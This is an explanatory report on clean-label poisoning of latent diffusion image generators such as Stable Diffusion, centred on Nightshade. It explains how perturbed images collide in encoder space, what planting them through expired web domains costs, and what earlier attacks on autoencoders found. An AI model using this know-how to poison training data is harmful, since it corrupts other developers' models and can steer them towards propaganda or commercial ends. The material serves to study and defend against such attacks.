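# Feature-space proximity and clean-label poisoning of image generators

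## How latent image generators are trained and where poison enters

Text-to-image generators are trained on very large collections of captioned pictures, most of which their developers copy from the web. Data poisoning is the practice of planting examples in such a collection so that the trained model misbehaves. In the clean-label form, the planted caption is true of what a person sees. For example, an attacker might alter the pixels of a dog photograph captioned "dog", too slightly for most viewers to notice, so that the first network inside the generator converts it into nearly the same numbers as a picture of a cat. If enough such pairs get into the training data, the generator starts drawing cats for people who ask for dogs. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Chicago, is the standard example. It describes a tool that makes these pictures and includes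 the dog-to-cat illustration used here.

The attack exploits an ordinary engineering decision: which parts of a generator the developers train, and in what order.

### From pixels to latent and back

This report concerns latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, mainly to save computing time. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels. The strongest took 150 to 1,000 GPU days to train, and much of that computation went into detail that no viewer would notice. Rombach and colleagues used one network to compress images and another to learn to generate them in compressed form.

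The compressing network is the encoder, and its output, a smaller array of numbers, is the latent. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* gives the sizes for early Stable Diffusion, the open generator that grew out of this work. The encoder divides height and width by eight and describes each cell of the resulting grid with four numbers. A 512×512 colour picture holds 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. Its latent holds 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, or one for every 48 in the picture. Some later encoders compress less. In *FullFlow* (2026), the encoder from Stable Diffusion 3 turns a 256×256 picture into a 16 × 32 × 32 array, which is also 16,384 numbers but for a quarter of the area. A decoder turns latents back into pictures. Developers train the encoder and decoder together, as an autoencoder, to reproduce pictures that look right, but encoding and decoding loses some detail.

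The denoiser learns what a prompt should look like. In early Stable Diffusion it is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input and expands it again; many newer generators use a transformer instead. A text encoder converts the caption into vectors for the denoiser. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The vectors enter the denoiser through cross-attention, which lets each location in the latent draw on the words relevant to it, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains.

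To make a new picture, the program starts from a latent of random noise. The denoiser, guided by the prompt, cleans it up over a few dozen steps, and the result goes to the decoder. The encoder is used only during training, so that is when a doctored photograph can do harm.

### What the denoiser trains on

One training step goes as follows. The program takes a picture x with its caption, computes the latent z = Enc(x), draws random noise ε of the same shape, and mixes the two into a noisy latent z_t. The denoiser receives z_t and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts its weights to make this quantity small:

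E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖²

Here ε is the added noise, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The timestep t sets the amount of noise, so the latent is nearly intact at small t and almost entirely lost at large t. The caption, after the text encoder has turned it into vectors, is c. The denoiser's prediction is ε_θ, where θ denotes the denoiser's adjustable weights. The double bars and the square denote the sum of squared differences over all entries of the array, and E denotes the average over pictures, captions, noise draws and timesteps.

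Learning to predict noise teaches the denoiser what a dog looks like because the mixing rule ties the noise to the clean latent. In the usual setup, the rule is z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. Together, z_t and the noise determine the clean latent, and z_t and the clean latent determine the noise, so a good prediction of one gives a good prediction of the other. When the noise is heavy, z_t contains little information about z, and the denoiser relies mostly on the caption. The prediction that minimises squared error is then roughly the average of the latents paired with that caption, so enough cat-like latents captioned "dog" will shift it. Newer models often train by flow matching, where the network predicts the direction between noise and latent instead of the noise itself, but the target still comes from z.

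The photograph x enters the formula only through z, and the encoder that computes z does not change while the denoiser trains. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder first and then trained the denoiser in what they call a fixed space. They therefore avoided a delicate balance between reconstruction and generation quality, and could use one autoencoder for many generators. Developers still work this way. Microsoft's team, in *Lens* (2026), froze the image and text encoders and optimised only the denoiser. The research group MOSI.AI, in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), also froze both encoders, and both teams used the image encoder from a generator named FLUX.2. For *FullFlow*, the developers encoded about 280,000 pictures once, saved the latents to disk and trained the denoiser on them without loading the encoder.

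(The text encoder has a less tidy history. Rombach and colleagues trained theirs jointly with the denoiser; Stable Diffusion switched to a fixed one.)

A person who saw the doctored dog photograph filed with the cats would notice the mistake and correct it. Nothing corrects a frozen encoder that makes the same mistake, because no error signal reaches its weights, and the denoiser has no pixels to compare the latent against. The poisoner can download a public encoder and compute approximately what the denoiser will receive. The result is only approximate because trainers resize and crop pictures before encoding them. The Microsoft team, for example, used 27 combinations of size and shape in the later stage of training, and each of them alters the pixels that the encoder gets.

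Not every generator fits this description. *DiffusionBench* (2026) tests one training recipe with a wide range of encoders, including general-purpose vision networks such as DINOv2 in place of the usual autoencoder, and encoders that developers tuned jointly with a denoiser and then froze. It also covers pixel-space models, which have no encoder to attack.

### Where a stranger's picture gets in

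Outsiders have no direct access to any of these networks during training, but they supply many of the pictures. Stable Diffusion v1 was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a public list of about five billion image web addresses, each with a caption. Developers still use scraped data of this kind. MOSI.AI started with about 5 billion pictures from LAION's successor and similar collections, removed duplicates and AI-made images to reach 3 billion, and deliberately filtered no further. The Microsoft team filtered much more heavily, checking for blur, watermarks, sexual content and poor aesthetics, among other things, but they list no check for poison.

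Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of picture-and-caption pairs to the data and has a copy of some open generator, but has no access to the victim's training run. The pairs can enter while a developer trains a model from scratch or later, when the developer trains a finished model further. Training from scratch is expensive (about 150,000 GPU hours, or $600,000, for the first Stable Diffusion), so developers often continue from an existing model. CompVis made version 1-2 by continuing from 1-1, and both 1-3 and 1-4 by continuing from 1-2. Those continuations used filtered subsets of the same LAION data, so they are evidence that developers resume training, but not that they regularly add newly scraped pictures. For evidence of new data, Shan and colleagues point to companies such as NovelAI and Scenario.gg, which keep training public models on new data suited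 to their products.

The amount of poison an attacker needs depends on whether the model is trained from scratch or updated with new data. In the continued-training experiments, the Nightshade team updated Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd with 100,000 clean LAION pairs (an appendix gives 50,000). Nightshade needs roughly 100 poisoned pairs in this setting, about 0.1% of a 100,000-pair update. For training from scratch, the team had the resources to train only a small model on a million pairs, and the number of poisoned pairs had to equal about 2% of the clean pairs related to the targeted word.

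*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that an outsider could deliberately place pictures in a big public dataset, and works out the price. LAION distributes web addresses and captions rather than pictures, so each trainer downloads the pictures afresh. When a domain expires, whoever buys it can change the pictures that later downloaders receive, but not the captions, which stay as listed. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets and, without serving any poison, counted more than 800 downloads that they could have tampered with.

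Access is therefore cheap, but it may not provide enough dog pictures. Shan and colleagues found "dog" in about 0.1% of captions in one LAION subset. If the rate is similar in LAION-400M, $60 worth of domains chosen only for price would hold some 40 dog pictures, while 2% of all the dog captions would be roughly 8,000. This is a crude extrapolation from a small model. A buyer could also choose domains by their captions, and a rarer concept would need far fewer pictures. Carlini and colleagues chose pictures by caption in their own trial. Replacing 1,000 of them, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed how a model classified a chosen image in 60% of cases, though the model was a CLIP-style classifier, not a generator.

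Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, are more dismissive, calling the ability to manipulate massive public datasets an impractical assumption. They instead study poisoned add-ons, the small files that hobbyists download to give a generator a new style or character. Their objection seems wrong about access, given the $60 cost. It is more plausible for poisoning a common word in a large model trained from scratch, and weakest for modest updates to existing models, where a hundred pictures can be enough.

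Trainers can defend against swapped pictures by checking cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints of the original files, and discarding any file that has changed. Six of the ten datasets now include hashes. This check can remove much of a dataset: of 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original file exactly. Hashes also don't help when a picture was already perturbed when its owner first posted it. Nightshade's users post their own perturbed pictures and can't control whether a crawler collects them, which is why the team wanted a poison that works in small amounts. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that anyone had exploited expired domains and found none, but their search covered downloads only up to 2022, before Nightshade existed.

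Captions have changed most since then. For *Lens*, the Microsoft team had a language model write a new description for each of 800 million pictures, averaging about 109 words. MOSI.AI mixed original and machine-written captions in a 20:80 ratio. If an outsider captions a picture "dog", that word may therefore never reach the denoiser. The picture still does, and the outcome then depends on whether the captioning model also describes it as a dog.

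### Who poisons, and why

Poisoning is a security problem for companies that train models, but Nightshade's inventors and many artists regard it as a deterrent. Ben Zhao, who helped to create Nightshade, says in the University of Chicago's *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy* that the tool gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright". Companies can ignore opt-out lists and no-crawl notices, so Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed scraping costly enough that paying for a licence becomes the better deal. Artists downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days. Shawn Shan, the lead author, conceded to Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that it cannot affect pictures companies have already collected. He still counts it as a win if companies learn to filter out poisoned pictures, because the artists wanted them left out anyway. The technique works equally well for other aims. Shan and Keegan discussed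 how a carmaker could steer the prompt "luxury cars" towards its own brand, and Chen and colleagues expect attackers to target generators for propaganda as well as for profit.

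## Looking alike and lying close in an encoder's space

Let x be the original dog photograph, δ the perturbation, xᵃ the anchor image (say, a picture of a cat) and F the encoder. The poisoner wants x + δ to look like x to people, while F(x + δ) lies close to F(xᵃ). The dog photograph and the cat picture need not look alike.

Anyone with a copy of the encoder can compute the distance between two pictures' latents. Whether the pictures look alike depends on viewers, so researchers either ask people or use a formula that approximates their answers. A caption can remain true even after a picture has visibly changed, since a dog photograph covered in speckle still shows a dog. Poisoners make smaller changes than a true caption would allow because they also want the picture to pass inspection by the person training the model.

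### How alike two pictures look

The simplest formulas compare pixel values. The largest pixel change is the biggest change to any single colour value, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. These measures can disagree badly. Brightening all 786,432 values of a 512×512 picture by 4 levels gives a largest change of 4 and an L2 distance of about 3,547. Changing one value by 200 gives 200 on both measures, which is fifty times the brightening's largest change but only about an eighteenth of its L2 distance. Neither formula accounts for how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. As Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, blurring a photograph changes its look a great deal but produces only a small L2 distance.

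SSIM (short for structural similarity) compares statistics of small regions instead of individual values. LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, uses a neural network. A program feeds both pictures to a network that already knows how to classify photographs, records the activations (the numbers that the network computes along the way) at several layers, and calculates

d(x, y) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (a_{l,hw}(x) − a_{l,hw}(y))‖²

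At layer l, the activations form a grid of H_l × W_l positions. Each position holds a list of numbers, a_{l,hw}, which the program rescales to length 1. It then multiplies the list entry by entry (⊙) by the weights w_l, which Zhang and colleagues chose to fit human judgements. The program averages the squared differences between the two pictures over the grid and adds up the layers, so identical pictures score 0. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a method for detecting AI-made images, uses activations mainly from five layers of the classifier VGG16.

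Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements by showing people a patch 64 pixels wide with two distorted versions and asking which was closer to the original. People often disagree on such questions. Some disagreement is unavoidable because similarity has several senses, and the team gives the example of whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. A typical person would match the other answers 73.9% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. L2 reached 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. Three classification networks reached between 67.0% and 68.9% before the team fitted any weights. The best network therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between guessing and human agreement, while L2 closed a little over half.

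LPIPS is also a distance in a feature space, but it uses a different network from the generator's encoder, and small pixel changes can distort its rankings as well. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) started from 12,227 cases in which everyone asked had picked the same distorted patch as the closer one. They then altered that patch by less than 4 levels out of 255 to make the measure rank the other patch closer. Among the cases where LPIPS had first matched people's choice, its ranking flipped in 78% when the underlying network was AlexNet and 88% when it was VGG. SSIM flipped in 54% and L2 in only 24%. Changing a single pixel flipped the AlexNet version in 82% of cases. The measures closest to human judgement are not always the most fragile, since DISTS, another measure, was nearly as accurate as LPIPS on these cases and flipped in 21%, although changing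 a single pixel flipped it far more often.

Other tests gave similar results. In *R-LPIPS* (2023), nearly imperceptible changes pushed the LPIPS score of almost every test photograph above 0.5, a level at which people are supposed to see the difference. *LipSim* (2023) reports the same weakness in DreamSim, another learned measure of similarity.

All of these errors are false alarms, where the score is large but the pictures look the same. They do a poisoner little harm, because they only make the program reject perturbations that nobody would have noticed. The reverse error, a small score for a visible change, would matter more, but these experiments don't measure how often it happens with LPIPS. Shan and colleagues limited Nightshade's perturbations to an LPIPS score of 0.07, which is well below 0.5, although scores from different underlying networks are not strictly comparable. A low score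 makes it likely that a picture still looks right, but showing that people can't see the change requires testing it with human viewers.

### Distance under a named encoder

Two images x and y are close in feature space when ‖F(x) − F(y)‖, the straight-line distance between their outputs from an encoder F, is small. Each output is treated as a long list of numbers. Any claim of proximity has to specify the encoder, because two images can be close under Stable Diffusion's encoder and far apart under CLIP's.

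How small is small? Raw distances give no answer, since multiplying all of an encoder's outputs by ten would multiply every distance by ten without changing anything about the pictures. A ratio avoids the problem:

r = ‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖ / ‖F(x) − F(xᵃ)‖

The denominator is the distance from the original photograph to the anchor, and the numerator is the distance that remains after the perturbation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the latents of a dog photograph and a cat picture are 100 apart, and that a perturbation reduces this to 40. Then r = 0.4, and the perturbation has removed 60% of the distance. At r = 1 the distance to the anchor is unchanged, although the photograph's latent may have moved. At r = 0 the two latents are identical. A badly chosen perturbation can increase the distance, which makes r greater than 1. In early Stable Diffusion, whose latents contain 16,384 numbers,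 a distance of 100 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of 0.78 per number, and a distance of 40 to 0.31.

When r is below 0.5, the altered photograph must be nearer in the encoder's space to the picture it was moved toward than to the photograph it was made from; above 0.5, this isn't guaranteed. In the example, the perturbed latent lies 40 from the cat's latent, and the dog's original latent lies 100 from the cat's. One side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together, so the perturbed latent must be at least 100 − 40 = 60 from the dog's original latent, which is farther than its distance of 40 from the cat's.

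Nightshade's program minimises the squared distance, which makes progress look greater than it is. In this example, the perturbation reduces the distance by 60% and the squared distance by 84%, from 10,000 to 1,600.

Even when r is low, the perturbed latent's nearest neighbours may still be dogs, because r refers to only one anchor. This would happen if, for example, several ordinary dog photographs lay 30 from the latent. The value of r also does not indicate which part of the picture accounts for the remaining distance of 40. That distance could be spread thinly over the whole grid or concentrated in the few cells that cover the animal. In the second case, the latent may have taken on the cat picture's background but little of the cat.

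### What it means to be near a cat

What a small distance between two images implies depends on what the encoder learned to do. The term "feature space" is often used in discussions of poisoning as if there were only one such space, but three need to be distinguished: a classifier's last hidden layer, CLIP's image space and an autoencoder's latent space.

A classifier's last hidden layer feeds the step that chooses a label. Training arranges pictures in this layer so that the final step can separate each label from the rest, and pictures of cats therefore tend to lie together whatever the pose or background. In this layer, we can speak of a cat region, and an attacker who only wants the wrong label can aim for any point inside it. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured something similar slightly earlier in the network, in the last convolutional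 layer. Many pictures altered to fool a classifier lay unusually far from real pictures of their own class, and the great majority lay closer than usual to real pictures of the target class.

CLIP's image space also groups pictures by meaning, but it learns that meaning from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. Pictures that people would caption alike get similar outputs, and each output can be compared directly with the output for a piece of text. A picture near the cats in CLIP's space is therefore one that the word "cat" fits, by CLIP's measure. Shan and colleagues scored their attack this way, using CLIP to assign each generated picture to one of 91 objects or 30 styles.

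An autoencoder's decoder, by contrast, has to rebuild the picture from the latent, so the latent must retain where things are and what colour they are, whether or not those details help to tell a cat from a dog. In early Stable Diffusion, the latent is a grid that directly preserves the layout. A picture of a cat on a red sofa may therefore lie closer to one of a dog on the same sofa than to one of another cat in snow. This follows from the training goal and would not hold for every trio of pictures. A picture that lies close to a cat in latent space is close to a particular picture of a cat, with its pose, background and lighting, and there may be no compact region for cats in general. Nightshade's design fits this, since its program matches every poisoned photograph to one specific anchor rather than to an average cat.

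The decoder adds a constraint that classifiers lack. It receives only the latent, so two pictures with identical latents have identical reconstructions. If one shows a dog and the other a cat, the autoencoder must reproduce at least one of them badly. At r = 0, the poisoned dog photograph would have the same reconstruction as the cat anchor. At r = 0.4, the ratio alone isn't enough to predict the reconstruction.

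Some newer generators use general-purpose vision networks such as DINOv2 as the encoder. These networks probably group pictures by meaning more than an ordinary autoencoder does, so "close to a cat" could mean something between matching one picture and belonging to a class.

### Pictures that match in features but not in looks

Researchers could make different-looking pictures share features before modern neural networks became dominant. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) altered one picture so that it kept its original appearance but took on another picture's HOG features. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) is a hand-designed image summary that divides a picture into patches and records how strongly edges run in each direction within each patch. The alteration worked when the patches barely overlapped and less well as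 the overlap grew, probably because overlapping patches share pixels, so each shared pixel has to fit several histograms at once.

Later accounts make the result sound broader. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, describe it as showing that any two images can be made nearly identical in SIFT, a related descriptor, whereas Tatu and colleagues report it for HOG and with the limit on overlap. Mahendran and Vedaldi also raise a puzzle that applies to autoencoders. HOG, SIFT and the early layers of neural networks retain enough of a photograph for a program to largely reconstruct it, yet two different pictures can have nearly the same representation. They suggest that this requires specially computed noise, which almost never occurs in natural photographs. If that is right, faithful reconstruction of ordinary pictures does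 not guarantee that an encoder will treat perturbed ones correctly.

*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) describes the closest forerunner of a Nightshade picture. The team took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and chose a layer of a neural-network classifier. Without using class labels, they searched for the picture whose activations at that layer were closest to the guide's, while keeping every pixel value within a fixed distance of the source. The limit was 10 levels out of 255 in most tests, and at that setting the team saw little distortion and no trace of the guide in the altered pictures.

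They measured success with the ratio r. For Caffenet, a widely used classifier at the time, the average values were:

| Largest allowed pixel change (of 255) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r at an early layer (Conv2) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| r at the last hidden layer (FC7) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

At FC7, a change of at most 10 levels removed 88% of the distance to the guide. The altered picture also moved into the guide's neighbourhood, which the drop in distance alone would not establish. In 71 of 100 random pairs, the altered picture and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among the training photographs in the guide's class. Caffenet gave the altered picture the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's. The search succeeded about as well at FC7 on a copy of the network with suitably chosen random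 weights, so training on photographs can't be the whole explanation.

The early layer was much harder to shift. With the same limit of 10 levels, r stayed at 0.66, so the altered picture could still have been closer to its source than to the guide. When Sabour and colleagues matched pictures at another fairly early layer, images reconstructed from the activations there showed a mixture of source and guide. An autoencoder's latent must keep enough detail to rebuild a picture, so it resembles an early layer more than FC7. The comparison is loose, because Conv2 holds more numbers than its input while Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses its input 48 to 1. Still, it is a reason to measure the ratios for a generator's encoder rather than assume they would be as low as 0.12.

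The method worked less well on low-resolution pictures and handwritten characters, which sometimes needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. The match was also specific to one network. Other classifiers mislabelled 54% of the altered pictures on average, but usually not with the guide's label. An attacker therefore can't assume that the closeness will carry over to a model with a different encoder.

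The search that produced these pictures required them to stay recognisable. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) removed that requirement in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a stimulus that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at some stage of a network, whatever it looks or sounds like. To make a visual metamer, they started from random noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps until its activations matched those of a photograph. They discarded any metamer whose activations were no closer to the photograph's than those of random pairs of training images are to each other, and any that the network classified differently from the photograph.

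Human participants then saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or oven. Metamers matched at early stages of the networks stayed recognisable and often closely resembled the original. Recognition fell as the matched stage moved later, and was near the chance level of about 6% for the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The pattern held for all ten standard networks in the main experiments, including models with much larger training sets.

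A late-stage metamer of a dog photograph is a full feature collision because it shares the photograph's features but looks nothing like it. It would be useless as clean-label poison because nobody would label it a dog. Clean-label poisoning also needs the second constraint from Sabour and colleagues, which limits how much the picture may differ from an ordinary photograph.

A network's resistance to Sabour-style images doesn't guarantee that people will recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that withstood Sabour-style images about equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often than those of the other. Training networks on deliberately perturbed pictures also made their metamers more recognisable, though people still recognised late-stage metamers less often than natural photographs. Other networks generally failed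 to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50, a common image classifier. Much of the similarity between such a metamer and its photograph therefore exists only under the network used to make it.

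## Why small pixel changes can move a latent so far

Close to any given photograph x, an encoder behaves approximately like a linear formula:

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Jδ

The Jacobian, J, is a table with one row for each latent value and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one latent value changes as one pixel value changes. For a 512×512 picture in early Stable Diffusion, the table has 16,384 rows and 786,432 columns. The distance a perturbation moves one latent value is found by multiplying each pixel change by the matching entry in that value's row and adding up the products. Each product is tiny because each pixel change is tiny. But the sum can include hundreds of products or more, and someone who can compute J can choose the pixel changes so that all the products have the same sign and don't cancel.

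### How tiny changes add up

Consider a toy encoder in which each latent value depends only on its own 8×8 block of pixels. With three colours per pixel, that makes 192 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each has a weight of either +1/√192 or −1/√192, and the attacker may change each by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The attacker raises every pixel value that has a positive weight and lowers every one that has a negative weight. The latent value then moves by

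192 × (1/√192) × 8/255 = √192 × 8/255 ≈ 0.43

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the products cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) movement is 8/255, or about 0.03, roughly 14 times smaller. The factor of 14 is √192, so it would double if the latent value depended on four times as many pixel values.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument about classifiers. The limit on how much any one pixel can change doesn't depend on the size of the picture, but a larger picture has more pixels whose small changes can add up in the model's output. Even a purely linear model can therefore be fooled if it has enough inputs. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) called this the generally accepted explanation but proposed a different one.

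Whether 0.43 is a large movement depends on how much the latent value varies between ordinary pictures. If all 192 weights are positive, the latent value measures the brightness of the block. It runs from 0 for black to 13.9 for white, so 0.43 is only 3% of the range. If half the weights are positive and half negative, in a scattered pattern, a plain block gives a latent value of zero at any brightness. The perturbation then moves the latent value further than changing the whole block from black to white would. An attacker therefore gains most from latent values that respond to faint, fine patterns. An encoder probably needs some such latent values, because the decoder has to rebuild texture.

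The toy has one latent value per block, while early Stable Diffusion has four. If their patterns of weights are unrelated, a pixel change that moves one value the right way often moves another the wrong way. An attacker who wants to move all four equally can move each by about 0.16, which is still five times as far as random signs would move it. Over all 16,384 latent values, this adds up to a straight-line distance of about 21. If the latents of the dog photograph and the cat picture were 100 apart, as in the earlier invented example, the perturbation would remove at most about a fifth of the gap. The toy shows why the signs matter, but it can't predict the ratio r because a real encoder's weights may be larger or smaller.

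Patches in real encoders also overlap, so each latent value depends on pixels outside its own block. This gives the attacker more pixels to move each value, but each pixel also affects more values, so the pixel changes needed for different values conflict more.

Finally, a real encoder isn't linear, so J changes as the picture changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests how much this matters in classifiers that apply one linear formula within each small region of image space and switch to another at the region's border. Pictures and their altered versions lay in different regions, and a line in the attack direction crossed more borders than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out using a single J for the whole perturbation, but a weaker form of the adding-up argument still holds, because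 J only has to be accurate for a short step, after which an attacker can recompute it.

### Measurements on a latent diffusion model

In *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured how far latents move in a real generator. They studied three tools that perturb pictures to stop people from editing or imitating them with a latent diffusion model. PhotoGuard moves a picture's latent towards the latent of a chosen target picture, which is also how Nightshade works. AdvDM aims to maximize the error in the denoiser's noise prediction. Mist combines the two aims.

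The team tested the three tools on 600 pictures (anime, portraits, landscapes and artworks), and let each tool change a pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the toy's limit. For each picture, they rescaled the latent and pixel changes to make them comparable, then divided the largest change in any latent value by the largest change in any pixel value. The ratio was well above 1 for all three tools and reached about 10. It was high even for AdvDM, which isn't designed to move the latent any particular distance. The ratio can't be converted into r, because it depends on the rescaling and uses only the latent value that changed most.

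Xue and colleagues then passed the perturbed latents straight to the decoder, skipping the denoiser. The decoded pictures already showed the blur, garish colours or traces of the target picture that appeared when the full model edited the same pictures, so the corruption was present before denoising.

Xue and colleagues also attacked the denoiser directly, by changing latents instead of pixels. They allowed changes of up to 0.5 on the rescaled latents, almost ten times the limit for pixels, yet the noise predictions stayed reasonable. Even with much larger limits, the edited pictures still resembled the input pictures. They suggest that the denoiser is hard to disrupt because its input includes fresh random noise each time. They present these results as example pictures rather than success rates. The same kind of attack also failed on a pixel-space model.

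The most useful evidence about J from Xue and colleagues comes from a shortcut they devised to save computing time. To attack the whole model, AdvDM has to calculate how the denoiser's prediction responds to the latent and how the latent responds to the pixels. They skipped the first calculation, in effect replacing the denoiser's Jacobian with a constant. This cut the time per picture from about 65 seconds to 30, and the attack worked about as well. On FID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures, edits of unprotected pictures scored between 62 and 84, depending on the strength of the edit. The scores were 252 to 297 with AdvDM and 243 to 299 with the shortcut. If the denoiser's sensitivities had been important to the attack, leaving them out should have weakened it.

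All of these tests used altered pictures as input to an already trained model. A denoiser that is hard to fool in this way may still be easy to poison, because training adjusts its weights to fit whatever latents it receives.

### Autoencoders that rebuild the wrong picture

Several years earlier, researchers had attacked autoencoders on their own, trying to make the decoder produce a different picture. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried this on handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. They worked mainly with variational autoencoders, whose encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent value instead of a single number. They first tried to make the reconstruction itself match the target, but this only blurred it. They then attacked the latent, searching for the perturbation that minimised

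distance(F(x + δ), F(xᵃ)) + λ‖δ‖

where λ sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. They ran the search on 25 pairs of pictures with 100 values of λ each.

Autoencoders were much harder to attack than classifiers. Changes of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and a very close match to the target required heavy distortion of the input. Hand-tuning produced some compromises in which the altered picture still resembled the original and its reconstruction approached the target. Between the extremes, distortion increased almost linearly with similarity to the target.

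Tabacof and colleagues found the same proportionality inside classifiers, whose raw scores also change steadily as the distortion grows. A classifier's last step converts those scores into probabilities, which turns a modest change in scores into a sudden switch from one label to another. An encoder has no such step, so a poisoner who must stay within a tight perceptual budget may move the latent only part of the way to the anchor.

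Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, were more successful. They tested three attacks on images of digits, house numbers and faces. One fooled a classifier that they had trained on the latents, another targeted the reconstruction, and the last minimised the distance between latents. On house numbers, the latent attack produced about 85 convincing zeros per 100 reconstructions, compared with about 5 for the reconstruction attack. The two did equally well on digits, and the reconstruction attack did slightly better on faces.

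They also tested random noise of the same size as the perturbations on handwritten digits, and it did not significantly change the reconstructions. The attack's success therefore depended on the pattern of the changes, as the arithmetic in the toy example predicts.

The classifier attack shows that a wrong label is weak evidence that a latent has moved far enough to change the decoded picture. On digits, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the classifier always chose the attacker's target label, but many of the reconstructions did not turn into the target digit. Changing the label takes a smaller movement in the latent than making the decoder produce a different picture.

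However, the altered pictures did not always look like the originals. In a sample of twelve house numbers, eleven reconstructions showed the target digit, zero. But two of the twelve altered pictures already looked like zeros and another two could be read either way, so these pictures fail the clean-label requirement.

Resistance also varies with the design of the autoencoder. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, scored several designs from 0 to 100, where a higher score means an attacker has to distort the picture more to approach the target. Against attacks on the latent, a plain variational autoencoder averaged 25 and a convolutional one, which is closer to Stable Diffusion's, averaged 27. The most resistant version of DRAW, which builds a picture up over 16 steps, averaged 95. Its score fell to 47 against attacks on the reconstruction,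 so much of its advantage was limited to attacks on the latent.

Most of these experiments used very small pictures (Kos and colleagues' largest were 64×64), while a 512×512 picture gives an attacker far more pixel values to change. Tabacof and colleagues did find the house numbers easier to attack than the smaller, black-and-white digits, but they attributed this to the complexity of the model.

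### Why training produces such encoders

The arithmetic assumes that an encoder responds strongly to faint patterns, but doesn't explain why training would make it do so. Most explanations come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model make a mistake. This research nearly always studies classifiers, so each explanation needs checking before it is applied to an encoder trained only to reconstruct images.

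In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the faint patterns are real clues to what a picture shows. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive, meaning the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favour robust features, so the classifier also learns useful features that a small perturbation can reverse.

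To test this, they altered each training picture slightly until a classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the new classes at random, the classifier was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The altered patterns must therefore have contained information about the real classes.

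Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and mention a researcher who built some that do not use non-robust features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raise an objection that matters more for encoders. They trained models on datasets containing only non-robust features, using several methods, some without labels. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each model had learned, compared with the same kind of model trained on ordinary pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a model trained with labels kept about 65% of its usual accuracy and a diffusion model only 14%. With robust features, the diffusion model kept 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training.

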